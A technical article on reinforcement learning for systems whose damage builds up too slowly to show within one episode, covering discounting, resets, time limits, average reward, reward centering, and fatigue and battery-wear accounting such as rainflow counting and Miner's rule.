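# Reinforcement learning when damage builds up too slowly for one episode to show it

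## Why a single episode can hide lasting damage

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent acts in an environment, such as a simulated robot, a power station or a body of source code, and receives a number, called the reward, in response. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. Most training takes place in short, bounded runs called episodes, and the environment usually returns to a starting state after each one.

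Training in separate episodes works badly when harm builds up slowly. A motor loses a little of its life each time it runs hot, a battery loses a little capacity with each charge, a fishing fleet catches slightly more than the stock replaces, and a hasty software fix makes the next change slightly harder. The loss in one episode is too small to affect the score, but over thousands of episodes the total can determine whether the activity was worth doing.

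### States, returns and resets

Consider an agent that runs a machine in a factory. At each time step it receives the state of its environment, or whatever part of the state the sensors report: speed, load, temperature. A rule called the policy turns that information into an action, such as a new speed setting. The machine responds, a reward arrives, and the next step begins. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines the return from time t as the sum of the rewards still to come, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

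G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

In an episodic task, the sum includes only rewards up to the end of the episode. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Many learning methods use it to estimate future rewards, so an action with a poor immediate reward can still look good if it leads to a high-value state. For tasks that could run forever, Murphy replaces the sum with the average reward.

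The reset is an ordinary software operation. In Gymnasium, a widely used open-source interface for reinforcement learning environments (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, *Gymnasium*, 2024), one command puts the environment in an initial state and begins an episode, and another carries out a single action. Training uses both commands many times. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, typically a few seconds to a few minutes of operation.

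### How small the loss is

According to *Dynamic Valuation of Battery Lifetime* (Xu, 2020), one full charge and discharge reduces the capacity of a common type of lithium-ion cell (nickel-manganese-cobalt) by about 0.04%. Manufacturers often set a cell's end of life at 80% of its original capacity, which this cell would reach after about 500 cycles. On a damage scale where 0 is new and 1 is the end of life, each cycle adds about 1/500. Cycling a battery burns no fuel, so it adds almost nothing to the day's recorded costs.

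The figure is a middling one from laboratory tests at Sandia National Laboratories. In *Degradation of Commercial Lithium-ion Cells*, Preger, Barkholtz and colleagues (2020) cycled three types of cell for nearly three years at different temperatures, discharge rates and depths of discharge. The nickel-manganese-cobalt cells lasted from 200 to 2,500 full cycles, so their average capacity loss per cycle ranged from 0.1% to 0.008%. That is a twelvefold spread between cells of the same make, all operated within the manufacturer's limits. Capacity fell mostly in a straight line, a little faster at the start and the end. The researchers usually ran 125 to 1,000 cycles between capacity checks. When a controller trains on one-day episodes with one cycle a day, the battery is practically unchanged by the end of each episode.

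### A machine worth running gently

An example with invented numbers of about the same size shows how this affects a reward. A machine can be run gently or hard. Running it hard earns more per episode but wears it out four times as fast. A new machine costs 20,000.

| | Gentle use | Hard use |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per episode | 100 | 110 |
| Life consumed per episode | 1/2000 | 1/500 |
| Episodes per machine | 2,000 | 500 |
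| Earnings per machine | 200,000 | 55,000 |
| Earnings after replacement | 180,000 | 35,000 |
| Average per episode after replacement | 90 | 70 |

Hard use earns 10 more than gentle use in every episode. But it also reduces the machine's value by 40 each time, compared with 10 for gentle use, so over a long run it averages 70 per episode while gentle use averages 90. An agent that learns only from each episode's earnings will settle on hard use, and more training will only reinforce that choice.

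If a new machine cost less than about 6,700, hard use would be the better policy over the long run too. But the episode's earnings are the same whatever the machine's price, so an agent can't tell from them alone whether hard use is better in the long run.

### Four places where damage drops out

A reward may leave the damage out, as the machine's reward does by counting earnings but not the 20,000. Similarly, in robotics, learned controllers tend to send rapidly oscillating commands, and *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) points out that nothing in the standard training set-up accounts for smoothness. In the paper's toy task, the agent only had to close the gap between a number and a target, and the ideal action was exactly the size of the gap. Agents instead learned all-or-nothing corrections and jittered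 around the target. On a real quadrotor drone, an earlier controller that had followed the pilot's commands decently in simulation could overheat the motors or leave the drone unflyable. Adding a training penalty on differences between successive actions, and between actions in similar states, cut power consumption by almost 80%. The team measured power and smoothness but not motor life, so the reduction in wear is an inference, though a fair one.

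That earlier drone controller had trained on elaborate rewards meant to produce smooth flight, which suggests that adding a term to the reward does not guarantee that the agent learns from it. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty on changes between successive actions, raised gradually during training, on five simulated tasks with two learning algorithms. Oscillation fell in all ten combinations, and the average return did not fall in any of them. The jitter had not been increasing the return, but nothing had penalized it either. The machine is a harder case because hard use increases the return by 10 per episode, so a token penalty will not change the agent's choice. Where the reward omits damage, it needs a damage penalty of about the right size.

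Such a charge does not tell the agent how worn the machine is. The agent often cannot observe the health state, the slowly changing part of the state that records remaining life. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) gives wear on motors and joints as a standard example of what the sensors on a physical system miss, and the earlier *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds the mental state of people who use a recommender system. To the agent, the hidden change looks like drift or noise. For example, the same pump setting moves less water than it did last year. If a new machine and a nearly worn-out one produce identical readings, the policy has to treat them alike, and the value function has to assign them the same expected return.

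Here the remedy is a sensor, or an estimate built from past observations. In principle the agent should act on a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden condition given everything observed so far. Murphy notes that finding the exact belief state and the best policy for it takes far too much computation in general, so practical systems give the policy a stretch of recent observations or a memory. For slow damage, that stretch has to be very long. A well-known game-playing agent used its last four video frames, which are enough to show which way a ball is moving but not that a bearing has lost 1/500 of its life. Agents also typically clear their internal state when a new episode starts, which erases any evidence of wear stored there.

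How much a wear signal helps seems to depend on the body. *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) studies an agent that has only one body and cannot learn how fast it wears, because every trial that would reveal the rate wears the body further. In a simulation of 2,000 floor layers' knees, a pain-like signal plus a memory of which tasks had hurt raised the average age at which working life ended from 55.2 to 59.6. With the signal but no memory beyond the day, the gain was about one year. In a simulated care robot, reading the signal raised service life from 51 months to 323, but adding memory reduced it by 34 months. An agent that had already trained on a whole population of knees gained only 0.65 years from the signal, because it had learned most of the useful caution in training. When units wear at similar rates, a good general schedule may therefore work nearly as well as a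 sensor on each one.

Suppose now that the agent can read the wear and that the reward includes the bill for a new machine. Under hard use, that bill arrives in one episode out of 500, so the returns of the other 499 don't include it. Discounting has the same effect within a long run. In Murphy's example, where each step lasts a tenth of a second, a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of two seconds. The remedy is to make the return reflect the later consequence, either by lengthening the episode or by adding a value for the machine's condition at the end of it.

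*A Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning Approach for Degradation-Aware Long-Term Charging Optimization in Batteries* (2025) uses the longer episode. Each step is a complete charge, and each episode has 100 of them. At Xu's rate, the battery would lose 4% of its capacity in one episode, a fifth of the way to its rated end of life. That is long enough for ageing to show, and the learned policy lowered the current in the constant-current part of the charge as the battery went through more cycles. The drawback is that control is coarse, because the policy chooses only one charging rate per cycle.

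*Active management of battery degradation in wireless sensor network* (2025) trained an agent on 30-day episodes of 240 steps, then tested it over twelve continuous months, with and without a degradation term. This is a sensible test of whether behavior learned over a month holds up over a year. But the comparison removed the term from the state and the reward at the same time, so it cannot separate the benefit of observing the damage from the benefit of penalizing it.

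Looking past the end of an episode does not help an agent if every reset gives it a new machine without penalty. Hard use is then the best policy in the world it trains in, and it never gets experience of running a worn machine. Sharma and colleagues complain that the episodic setting hides the drawbacks of assuming that someone or something will always put things back. Even research on wear can work this way. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy* (2020), an agent controlling a simulated electric motor trained for 3,000 ten-second episodes, all starting from the same initial values. Its reward used a prediction of the motor's remaining life, so wear did count within an episode, but no episode began with a motor that an earlier episode had worn down.

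When resets repair the machine, the fix is to carry its health state over from one episode to the next, or at least to start episodes at many different levels of wear. *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (2023) analyses the carry-over version, in which each episode starts from the final state of the previous one. Its agent still maximises a return over a fixed number of steps, so the return excludes damage that matters only later. The analysis also assumes that every episode can begin from a state in which some policy avoids a reset, which is false for a machine that must eventually be replaced.

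Evaluation needs the same correction as training. Sharma and colleagues distinguish two ways to score an agent. One tests the finished policy from a fresh start, and the other averages reward over the agent's whole lifetime. In the machine example, hard use beats gentle use 110 to 100 on the first measure but loses 70 to 90 on the second, which includes the replacement bill.

An engineer can address several of these gaps by subtracting a fixed penalty for wear from each episode's reward. If the penalty is 10 for a gentle episode and 40 for a hard one, the returns become 90 and 70, and the agent learns gentle use even when episodes are short and a full repair follows each one. But the engineer has to work out both penalties beforehand from the wear rates, the replacement cost and an assumption about what the machine's remaining life is worth. Because the penalties are fixed, the agent also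 cannot learn from them to run the machine hard in the last weeks before the factory closes, when the machine's remaining life is worth nothing.

### Accidents and late rewards

Slow damage is easy to confuse with the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a different machine earns 110 per episode and never wears, but has a 1 in 500 chance in each episode of destroying itself and losing 20,000. Its long-run average is also 70. Because the loss falls within the episode in which the accident happens, the average return over enough episodes reveals the danger. Too small a sample can still miss it, since a run of 500 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no accident. In contrast, hard use of the machine that wears, with a free reset, still averages 110 over a million episodes. Maass draws a related contrast between the end of a working life through wear, which resembles an event with a probability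 near one, and an accident, which has a probability near zero.

Damage that doesn't show within an episode is different from an ordinary delayed reward. A chess program may learn whether its opening was good only when the game ends, but the result still counts toward that game's return. Battery wear can also work this way. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a penalty that arrives only when a charging cycle closes, with zero at most other steps, and finds this signal inefficient and unstable to learn from. If the cycle closes before the episode ends, the return is still correct, and a better learning algorithm will get closer to the right policy. With the machine, the return leaves out the damage, so a better algorithm learns to use the machine hard sooner.

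## Discounting, time limits and resets

An agent can fail to learn about the cost of replacing a machine even when the reward includes that cost and the machine is never repaired for free. The discount factor can shrink the cost to almost nothing, and cutting off the return at the end of an episode can remove the rest.

### How far a discount factor reaches

If a reward of 1 arrives at every step forever, the discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). The first 1/(1−γ) rewards add up to the same total without discounting, so this number of steps is called the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls this the quasi-horizon and uses "effective horizon" for the delay at which a reward's weight falls to one half, which is ln 2/ln(1/γ), or about 69 steps for γ = 0.99.

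Suppose an episode on the factory machine lasts 1,000 steps, and hard use wears the machine out in 500 episodes, or 500,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, a reward one episode away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. For the penalty for wearing the machine out to have half weight when the machine is new, γ has to be about 0.9999986, which gives an effective horizon of about 720,000 steps.

In a worked example, the usual discount factor of γ = 0.99 achieves little even though the agent can read the wear, the reward includes the 20,000 bill, and the run continues without resets. The best policy for the discounted return runs the machine hard until about 270 steps of hard use remain, then gently for the last 1,100 steps or so to put off the bill. Over the long run, this policy still averages about 70 per episode, the same as hard use throughout.

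Raising γ gives later damage more weight, but it slows learning. Many methods estimate the value of each state from the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. One full round of exact updates is guaranteed only to reduce the largest error to γ times its previous size. At γ = 0.99, 69 rounds are enough to halve the error, but at the machine's γ it can take 500,000. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) attribute slow convergence and possible instability to this weakened contraction.

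The returns also get noisier because they add up random variation over many more steps. If each reward varies independently, the standard deviation of the return is about 7 times that of a single reward at γ = 0.99 and about 600 times at the machine's γ.

Setting γ that close to 1 also makes the values very large. A gently run machine earns 0.09 per step after replacement costs, so its value is around 65,000. Replacing one gentle step with a hard one lowers the long-run return by only about 0.02, so the value estimate has to resolve a difference of one part in three million. *Stability and Sensitivity Analysis of Relative Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) traces slow learning near γ = 1 to the same large term and describes the estimation problem as ill-conditioned. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained agents to adjust a genetic algorithm's settings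 and found that larger discount factors helped with long-range planning but made training less stable.

### When the clock runs out

An episode can end because the task is over, which Towers and colleagues call termination, or because the time allowed has run out, which they call truncation. Their example is a racing car about to crash just beyond the finish line. The crash doesn't matter if the race really ends at the line, but if the programmer only cut the episode off there, the driver should have slowed down.

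Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show how the distinction enters the arithmetic. When a step earns reward r and leads to state s′, the target for the value estimate is:

- r, if the task has ended;
- r + γ v̂(s′), otherwise, including when the time limit has cut the episode short.

Here v̂(s′) is the agent's estimate of what the next state is worth. Using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping, and Pardo and colleagues call it partial-episode bootstrapping when it is done at a time limit. They consider it a common mistake to treat every time limit as a termination.

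"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" includes a toy problem that closely resembles damage. At each step the agent can wait, which earns no reward, or jump, which earns 1 but lands it in a trap with a penalty of 1 at every later step. If the episode really ends at a fixed time and the agent observes the time remaining, the best policy is to wait and jump on the last step, because the episode ends before any penalty arrives. In a simulated hopping robot, agents that observed the time remaining learned to throw themselves forward just before the episode ended. With partial-episode bootstrapping, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

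A hopping robot passes through much the same postures every second, so it encounters in 200 steps nearly everything it will meet later, whereas the factory machine changes permanently. The table ignores discounting, and V is the value of the machine at the start of the episode.

| Treatment of the time limit | Gentle episode | Hard episode | Choice learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as the end of the task | 100 | 110 | Hard |
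| Last state valued, wear hidden | 100 + V | 110 + V | Hard |
| Last state valued, wear visible, new machines only | 100 + a guess | 110 + a guess | Depends on the guesses |
| Last state valued, wear visible, machines of every age | 100 + V − 10 | 110 + V − 40 | Gentle |

When the wear is hidden, both episodes end in states that look the same, so bootstrapping adds the same amount to each. When the wear is visible but every episode starts with a new machine, the agent never sees a machine past 1/500 of its life. No episode includes the 20,000 cost, and the agent's estimate of a slightly worn machine's value is pure extrapolation. The cost enters the data only when some episodes start close to failure, and the value estimates can then carry it back, state by state, to newer machines. Pardo and colleagues say more generally that their method needs reliable predictions, and they recommend varying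 the starting states when short episodes can't reach every state.

Partial-episode bootstrapping has one advantage for simulated wear. The agent never learns from the jump between the last state of one episode and the first state of the next, so the free repair at the reset does not itself raise the value of a worn machine. But the method leaves the discount in place. With γ = 0.99, the agent uses the machine hard until shortly before the bill, even with the set-up in the table's last row. An engineer can also calculate the last state's value instead of having the agent learn it, as a later section describes.

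### Average reward

For a task without a natural end, the alternative is to drop the discount and maximize the average reward per step:

r̄(π) = lim (1/T) E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] as T grows without limit,

where π is the policy. On this measure gentle use wins by 90 to 70 per episode, and nobody has to choose a horizon.

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting is ill-posed for continuing tasks when the agent uses function approximation, meaning a compact formula such as a neural network instead of a table with an entry for every state. A policy is usually defined as optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state. Such a policy always exists with a full table, but a compact formula may be unable to represent it. Among the policies the formula can represent, one may be better in some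 states and worse in others, so none may be optimal by this definition.

In the machine example, suppose γ = 0.99 and the policy has to treat all machines alike. Hard use has the higher discounted value on a new machine, but gentle use has the higher value on one with 100 steps of hard use left. Which policy is better overall therefore depends on how much weight each state gets. If each state is weighted by the share of time the policy spends there, the ranking is the same as the ranking by average reward, whatever γ is.

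Ordinary discounted algorithms don't necessarily maximize average reward. They pick the action with the highest discounted value in each state, and that choice depends on γ. Naik and colleagues describe an agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps, where a low γ favors the smaller reward. Above some critical discount factor, the two objectives favor the same policy, but the critical value depends on how long actions take to have their effects, which is rarely known in advance. For the machine, gentle use throughout becomes the best discounted policy only once the effective horizon passes about 1.05 million steps. At 720,000 steps, where the bill gets half weight, the best discounted policy still runs a new machine hard for about the first fifth of its life, but it loses little average reward, earning close to 89 per episode.

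One could instead rank policies by their discounted return from the starting state, as episodic training does. Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to the early part of the system's life, when the system may never return to its starting state. An operator might also have a financial reason to discount, since money next year is worth less than money now. But if each episode is one day, an interest rate of 5% a year corresponds to an effective horizon of about 7.5 million steps, much longer than the horizon for a γ of 0.99, which is used for the convenience of the learning algorithm.

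Average reward also has defects, because it doesn't depend on when rewards arrive. In an example of Hutter's, an agent can collect a single reward at any time, and the reward rises toward 1 the longer the agent waits. An agent that maximizes over a longer lifetime waits longer, and in the limit it never collects. For the same reason, a one-time loss of 20,000 doesn't change an infinite average, however much it hurts the owner.

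According to Kazemi and colleagues, learning algorithms for average reward also typically need every state to be reachable from every other, so recovery from any damage must be possible. A machine that the factory replaces when it wears out meets this condition, but a fish stock that has collapsed for good does not. Hutter gives the loss of an arm as a real-world example where the condition fails.

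The theory of average-reward methods is also less settled than that of discounted ones. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) explains that the average-reward equations lack the contraction that discounting provides and do not have a unique solution. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports significant recent progress on average-reward methods but says many basic statistical questions remain open.

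### Reward centering

Five years after calling discounting ill-posed, some of the same researchers proposed a way to make it work better. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, treat average reward as the goal and γ as a setting of the algorithm. They start from a result of David Blackwell's from 1962, a Laurent-series expansion that splits the discounted value of a state s into three parts:

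v(s) = r̄/(1−γ) + ṽ(s) + e(s)

The discounted value of a state s is the sum of three parts. The first is the average reward times the effective horizon, which is the same for every state. The second, the differential value, measures how much better or worse than average the rewards will be after starting from s. The third is an error that goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The first part grows without bound as γ approaches 1, but it doesn't help the agent choose actions, because only differences between states matter for that.

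Their small example is a loop of three states, A, B and C. The step from A to B earns a reward of 3 and the other steps earn nothing, so the average reward is 1 per step. The discounted values of A, B and C are 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96 at γ = 0.9, and 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99 at γ = 0.99. Subtracting 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, from the second set leaves 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, close to the differential values of 1, −1 and 0.

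The remedy, called centering, is to subtract a running estimate of the average reward from each reward before learning from it. In a job-queue problem with γ = 0.999, a standard algorithm learned values of around 1,434, while the centered version learned values of around 0.5. The standard version performed worse as γ approached 1, but the centered version did not. The method doesn't carry over directly to episodic tasks. If a maze gives a reward of −1 for every step until the exit, centering turns every reward into zero, and the agent no longer has any reason to leave.

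Centering would remove the constant of about 65,000 from the factory machine's values, but it would not make the wear easier to notice. The value of a new machine would still be 20,000 higher than that of a worn-out one, and a single hard step would still change the value by 0.04.

### Long runs in practice

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested five standard algorithms on 21 continuing tasks adapted from simulated robots and Atari games. In five of the robot tasks, they removed resets. On three of those five, no algorithm tested learned a reasonably good policy in most of its runs. Bringing back occasional random resets greatly improved performance on those three. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, improved by 201% on a task where a humanoid has to stand up and by 1,384% on a swimming task, measured as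 gain over a random policy. The comparison used the best of three reset rates, which somewhat overstates the benefit of resets, but effects this large would remain under a stricter test.

Resets helped partly by freeing agents that had got stuck and partly by keeping them in states they had already seen. Without resets, one of the swimmer's joint angles drifted further and further from zero, so the agent kept receiving values it had never seen. Wrapping the angle to stay within one full turn restored much of the performance. A health state can't be wrapped this way, because a worn machine physically differs from a new one.

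Wan and colleagues tested the longer horizons that matter for slow damage by raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999, which lengthens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 1,000. On a humanoid running task with a reset after each fall, four algorithms lost 42% to 75% of their advantage over a random policy. With reward centering they lost 3% to 13%, and 1% to 10% at γ = 1, which centering makes possible. Some tasks without resets remained difficult. On the standing-up task, soft actor-critic with centering still lost about half its advantage when γ rose to 0.999. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) reports a similar decline on some tasks for its own version of the algorithm.

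Centering improved soft actor-critic by an average of 158% across the 15 robot tasks, but by only 7% when the swimmer task is excluded. The results show that a centered algorithm can tolerate a long horizon. However, none of the tasks contains damage that builds up over hundreds of thousands of steps, so they don't test whether the algorithm can learn from consequences that far away.

Another of the study's experiments is closer to the problem of paying for replacements. When a fall incurred a penalty instead of ending the task, agents often earned more reward by moving aggressively and falling more. With a penalty of 1 per fall, a humanoid trained with soft actor-critic fell about 215 times in 10,000 steps. With a penalty of 100, it fell about twice, and its reward before subtracting the penalties was practically the same. Other pairings of algorithm and robot gave different results, and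 a four-legged robot often earned less at the higher penalty. A continuing task therefore makes resets count in the agent's reward, but someone still has to choose the size of the penalty.

### Learning after deployment

One way to handle a machine whose behavior changes with age is to let its controller keep learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that deployed agents should keep learning whenever a trustworthy reward is still available and no policy the agent can reach is optimal. Their reasons include aging hardware, users whose preferences respond to the agent, changing goals, and situations that never came up in training.

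Their demonstration is the Rusting Pendulum, in which an agent has to swing a hinged rod upright and hold it there. Friction at the hinge grows roughly with the square of elapsed time, and the agent observes the rod's position and speed but not the friction. One agent learned throughout a single run of 250,000 steps without resets. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers also copied its policy and ran the copy without further learning. The later copies did as well as the learner on an ordinary pendulum but got worse on the rusting one, because they had never learned the larger forces that a stiff hinge requires. The pattern held across 30 runs, though the researchers acknowledge that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

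The experiment supports the case for adapting to wear. It can't test whether an agent would prevent wear, because the friction grows at the same rate whatever the agent does. On a real joint, pushing harder against rust might well speed up the damage, and a controller that compensates smoothly would keep the reward high while the damage grew. A fairer test of prevention would make the friction depend on the forces the agent had used.

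Continual learning doesn't lengthen the horizon by itself. One of the paper's success stories is Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that its makers update about every two hours from users' reactions. Programmers accepted its suggestions 28% more often after it began learning this way. But its objective includes only the reward for a single suggestion, so later consequences don't count, however often the model is updated.

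### Lifetimes the learner never saw

All these methods rearrange the experience an agent already has. Suppose an agent has run one machine hard for 300 episodes and earned 110 each time. Without a wear sensor, it has no evidence of whether the machine will last 500 episodes or 5,000. With a sensor, it knows that the reading is rising but not what happens when it reaches its maximum. Behdin and colleagues warn that agents may take rare disasters to be impossible, and agents may make the same mistake about a failure they have never experienced.

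The number of complete lifetimes needed depends on how close the decision is. If gentle use reliably gives 2,000 episodes, hard use is the worse choice whenever it gives fewer than 1,000. If hard use actually gives 500, running one or two machines until they wear out is enough to indicate the right choice. If it gives 900 on average, and individual machines vary with a standard deviation of 30%, about 29 machines would have to be run to the end for the estimate to fall two standard errors below 1,000. That would take about 26,000 episodes, or 71 years on a single production line at one episode a day. The robot runs in Wan and colleagues' tests without resets lasted 3 million steps, which would cover six lifetimes of hard use at 500 episodes each, or one and a half of gentle use.

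A simulator can run thousands of lifetimes in an afternoon and start episodes at any level of wear, but the agent then learns whatever wear model the programmer wrote. In the Sandia battery tests, the rate of wear depended heavily on how the laboratory ran the cells, so an agent trained in a simulator with one fixed rate would have learned the wrong rate for most conditions.

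## Turning accumulated fatigue into a cost at each step

A wear model can be used in the reward as well as in a simulator. If it gives the damage from each action, an engineer can subtract the cost of that damage immediately, which splits the 20,000 bill for a new machine into thousands of small charges. Even an agent with γ = 0.99 then has a reason to avoid wear, because it is charged when it acts. The next section covers how much a unit of damage should cost. Calculating the damage is itself difficult, because metals and batteries wear by cycles, and a cycle can take many steps to form.

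### From a load history to a damage total

Metal can crack under a load far below its breaking strength if the load rises and falls often enough, a process called fatigue. To estimate fatigue, engineers reduce the load record to its peaks and valleys and sort the swings between them into cycles.

Rainflow counting sorts a stress history into cycles. Suppose the stress in a part, in megapascals (MPa), rises from 0 to 60, dips to 20, climbs to 100 and returns to 0. The version that Shi, Xu and colleagues (2017) describe in *Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle Aging Mechanisms in Pay for Performance Settings* takes four successive turning points, here 0, 60, 20 and 100, and compares the three swings between them, which are 60, 40 and 80. The middle swing is no larger than either neighbor, so the procedure counts it as a full cycle of 40 and deletes its two turning points. That leaves a rise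 from 0 to 100 and a fall back to 0, which count as two half-cycles of 100. Treating the dip as an interruption matches the physics, because once the small cycle closes, the metal resumes its earlier path of stress and strain as if the dip had never happened.

The next ingredient is the number of cycles a part survives at each size of cycle. Laboratories measure it by loading test pieces until they break. Basquin's law is the simplest summary of the results:

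N(S) = N₀ · (S₀/S)^m

Here N(S) is the number of cycles to failure at stress S, N₀ is the number at a reference stress S₀, and m depends on the material. The law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales, as *Probabilistic formulation of Miner's rule and application to structural fatigue* (2023) notes. Suppose the part survives 1,000,000 cycles at 100 MPa and m is 5. Doubling the stress to 200 MPa divides the life by 2⁵, or 32, which leaves 31,250 cycles.

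Miner's rule adds up the fractions of life that the cycles use:

D = Σ nᵢ/Nᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of cycles of size i and Nᵢ is the number that would cause failure. The part should fail when D reaches 1. In the short record above, the large cycle uses one millionth of the part's life and the small one about a hundredth of that. Treating the four swings as four separate half-cycles would give a total 30% too low, because the rises of 60 and 80 are really parts of a single climb to 100.

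Over a whole episode, with invented counts, the calculation looks like this:

| Size of cycle | Cycles per episode (n) | Cycles to failure (N) | Damage (n/N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MPa | 10 | 31,250 | 0.00032 |
| 100 MPa | 200 | 1,000,000 | 0.00020 |
| 50 MPa | 2,000 | 32,000,000 | 0.00006 |
| Total | 2,210 | | 0.00058 |

At this rate the part lasts about 1,700 episodes. The ten largest cycles do 55% of the damage, and reducing them from 200 to 180 MPa would extend the part's life to about 2,200 episodes. An agent can therefore reduce wear a lot by avoiding a few of the largest cycles, if its reward distinguishes them from ordinary movement.

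### What Miner's rule ignores

Hectors and De Waele (2021), in *Cumulative Damage and Life Prediction Models for High-Cycle Fatigue of Metals*, call Miner's rule the universal standard for fatigue design but also list its faults. It ignores the order of the loads and any interaction between them. For example, a large load changes the metal at the tip of a crack, which alters the effect of later loads. In its basic form, the rule also leaves out cycles below the fatigue limit, the stress below which an undamaged part would never fail, although these cycles can add to damage that larger ones have started.

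The order of the loads matters a good deal. In tests that Hectors and De Waele review, the rule tended to predict too short a life when light loads came before heavy ones, and too long a life when heavy loads came first. Under random loads, predicted lives ten or more times too long were not uncommon.

One of the alternatives they describe, the damage curve approach of Manson and Halford, gives a sense of the size of the effect. For two blocks of loading, it predicts failure when

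(n₁/N₁)^a + n₂/N₂ = 1, with a = (N₁/N₂)^0.4.

If the part above uses up half its 200 MPa life before the stress drops to 100 MPa, Miner's rule leaves it half of its 100 MPa life. But with N₁ = 31,250 and N₂ = 1,000,000, the exponent a is 0.25, so the first block counts as 0.84 and 16% of the 100 MPa life remains. In the reverse order, a is 4, so the first block counts as 0.06 and 94% of the 200 MPa life remains.

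Rainflow counting does not correct for this, because although it uses the order of the turning points to find the cycles, it then counts a cycle early in the part's life the same as a late one. *Probabilistic characterization of the effect of transient stochastic loads* (2020) makes the same criticism. Penalizing an agent for damage by Miner's sum therefore gives it no incentive to do light work first, even where that would make the part last longer. Rescaling the penalty would fix the sum if it were wrong by the same factor for every policy, but an error that depends on the order of loads can change which policy is best.

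None of the nonlinear rules is widely accepted, according to Hectors and De Waele, and many need extra material constants. A two-phase version of Miner's rule needs only the same data as the original, and in one experimental comparison it overestimated life by 12% on average, against 37% for the original. Lifetimes also vary between identical parts, so the probabilistic paper defines N for a chosen probability of failure and shows how to calculate a survival probability from Miner's sum and a measure of the spread.

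### Cycle depth in batteries

Battery engineers borrowed this accounting, replacing stress with the state of charge, which runs from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). A cycle's size is its depth, the difference between its highest and lowest state of charge. Shi and colleagues write Φ(d) for the share of battery life that one full cycle of depth d uses. If a cell lasts 100,000 cycles at a depth of 10%, then Φ(0.1) is 1/100,000. A half-cycle (a charge or a discharge alone) uses half as much. As in Miner's rule, the total life used is the sum over all the half-cycles that rainflow counting finds.

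Safarzadeh Ravajiri, Drgoňa and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Battery Dispatch with Exact Rainflow Degradation via Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control*, use this curve for nickel-manganese-cobalt cells:

Φ(d) = 0.000524 · d^2.03

It has the same form as Basquin's law. A full-depth cycle uses about 1/1,900 of the cell's life and a half-depth cycle about 1/7,800. One cycle of depth 0.5 does about twice the damage of two cycles of depth 0.25, though both move the same amount of energy. Per unit of energy, full-depth cycles do nearly 11 times as much damage as cycles of depth 0.1, which agrees with the factor of ten that Shi and colleagues report for the same chemistry.

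The curve covers only wear from cycling. Temperature also strongly affects battery life, but Shi and colleagues leave it out, reasoning that grid installations normally keep their cells within a narrow temperature band.

### Why the same action can have different costs

Most reinforcement learning algorithms make the Markov assumption that the current state and action contain everything relevant to the next state and the reward. Damage from cycles violates this assumption when the state includes only the present charge.

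The damage done by charging a battery from 0.5 to 0.6 depends on what came before. If the battery was discharging until it reached 0.5, the step begins a new half-cycle of depth 0.1. If it has been charging since 0.1, the step deepens a half-cycle from 0.4 to 0.5, which does 9.6 times as much damage on Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues' curve. An agent that observes only the charge level can at best learn an average of the two damage values.

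The damage from a step also depends on what the battery does next. Suppose its state of charge rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and then starts to fall. If it falls to 0.5 and then rises to 0.9, the dip was a small cycle inside one long charge. If it keeps falling to 0.1, the discharge forms the other half of a deep cycle. Rainflow counting can't distinguish these cases until later. Penalizing the agent only when a cycle closes would bring back the sparse, unstable learning signal described earlier.

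The alternative is to penalize a half-cycle as it grows. The penalty at each step is the increase in Φ/2, so the running total is always up to date. To do this exactly, the agent's environment has to store the turning points of every open cycle, because when a small cycle closes, the count returns to the larger one around it. No fixed number of turning points is always enough, since any number of cycles can be nested inside one another. With the complete list stored, damage again depends only on the current state and action, and the penalties add up to the rainflow total, provided that Φ is zero for a cycle of zero depth.

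### A flat charge for the energy moved

The simplest fix is to divide the price of a new battery by the energy it should handle over its life and charge the agent that amount for every unit of energy moved. This cost depends only on the current action, so the Markov problem disappears, but a unit of energy costs the same in a shallow cycle as in a deep one.

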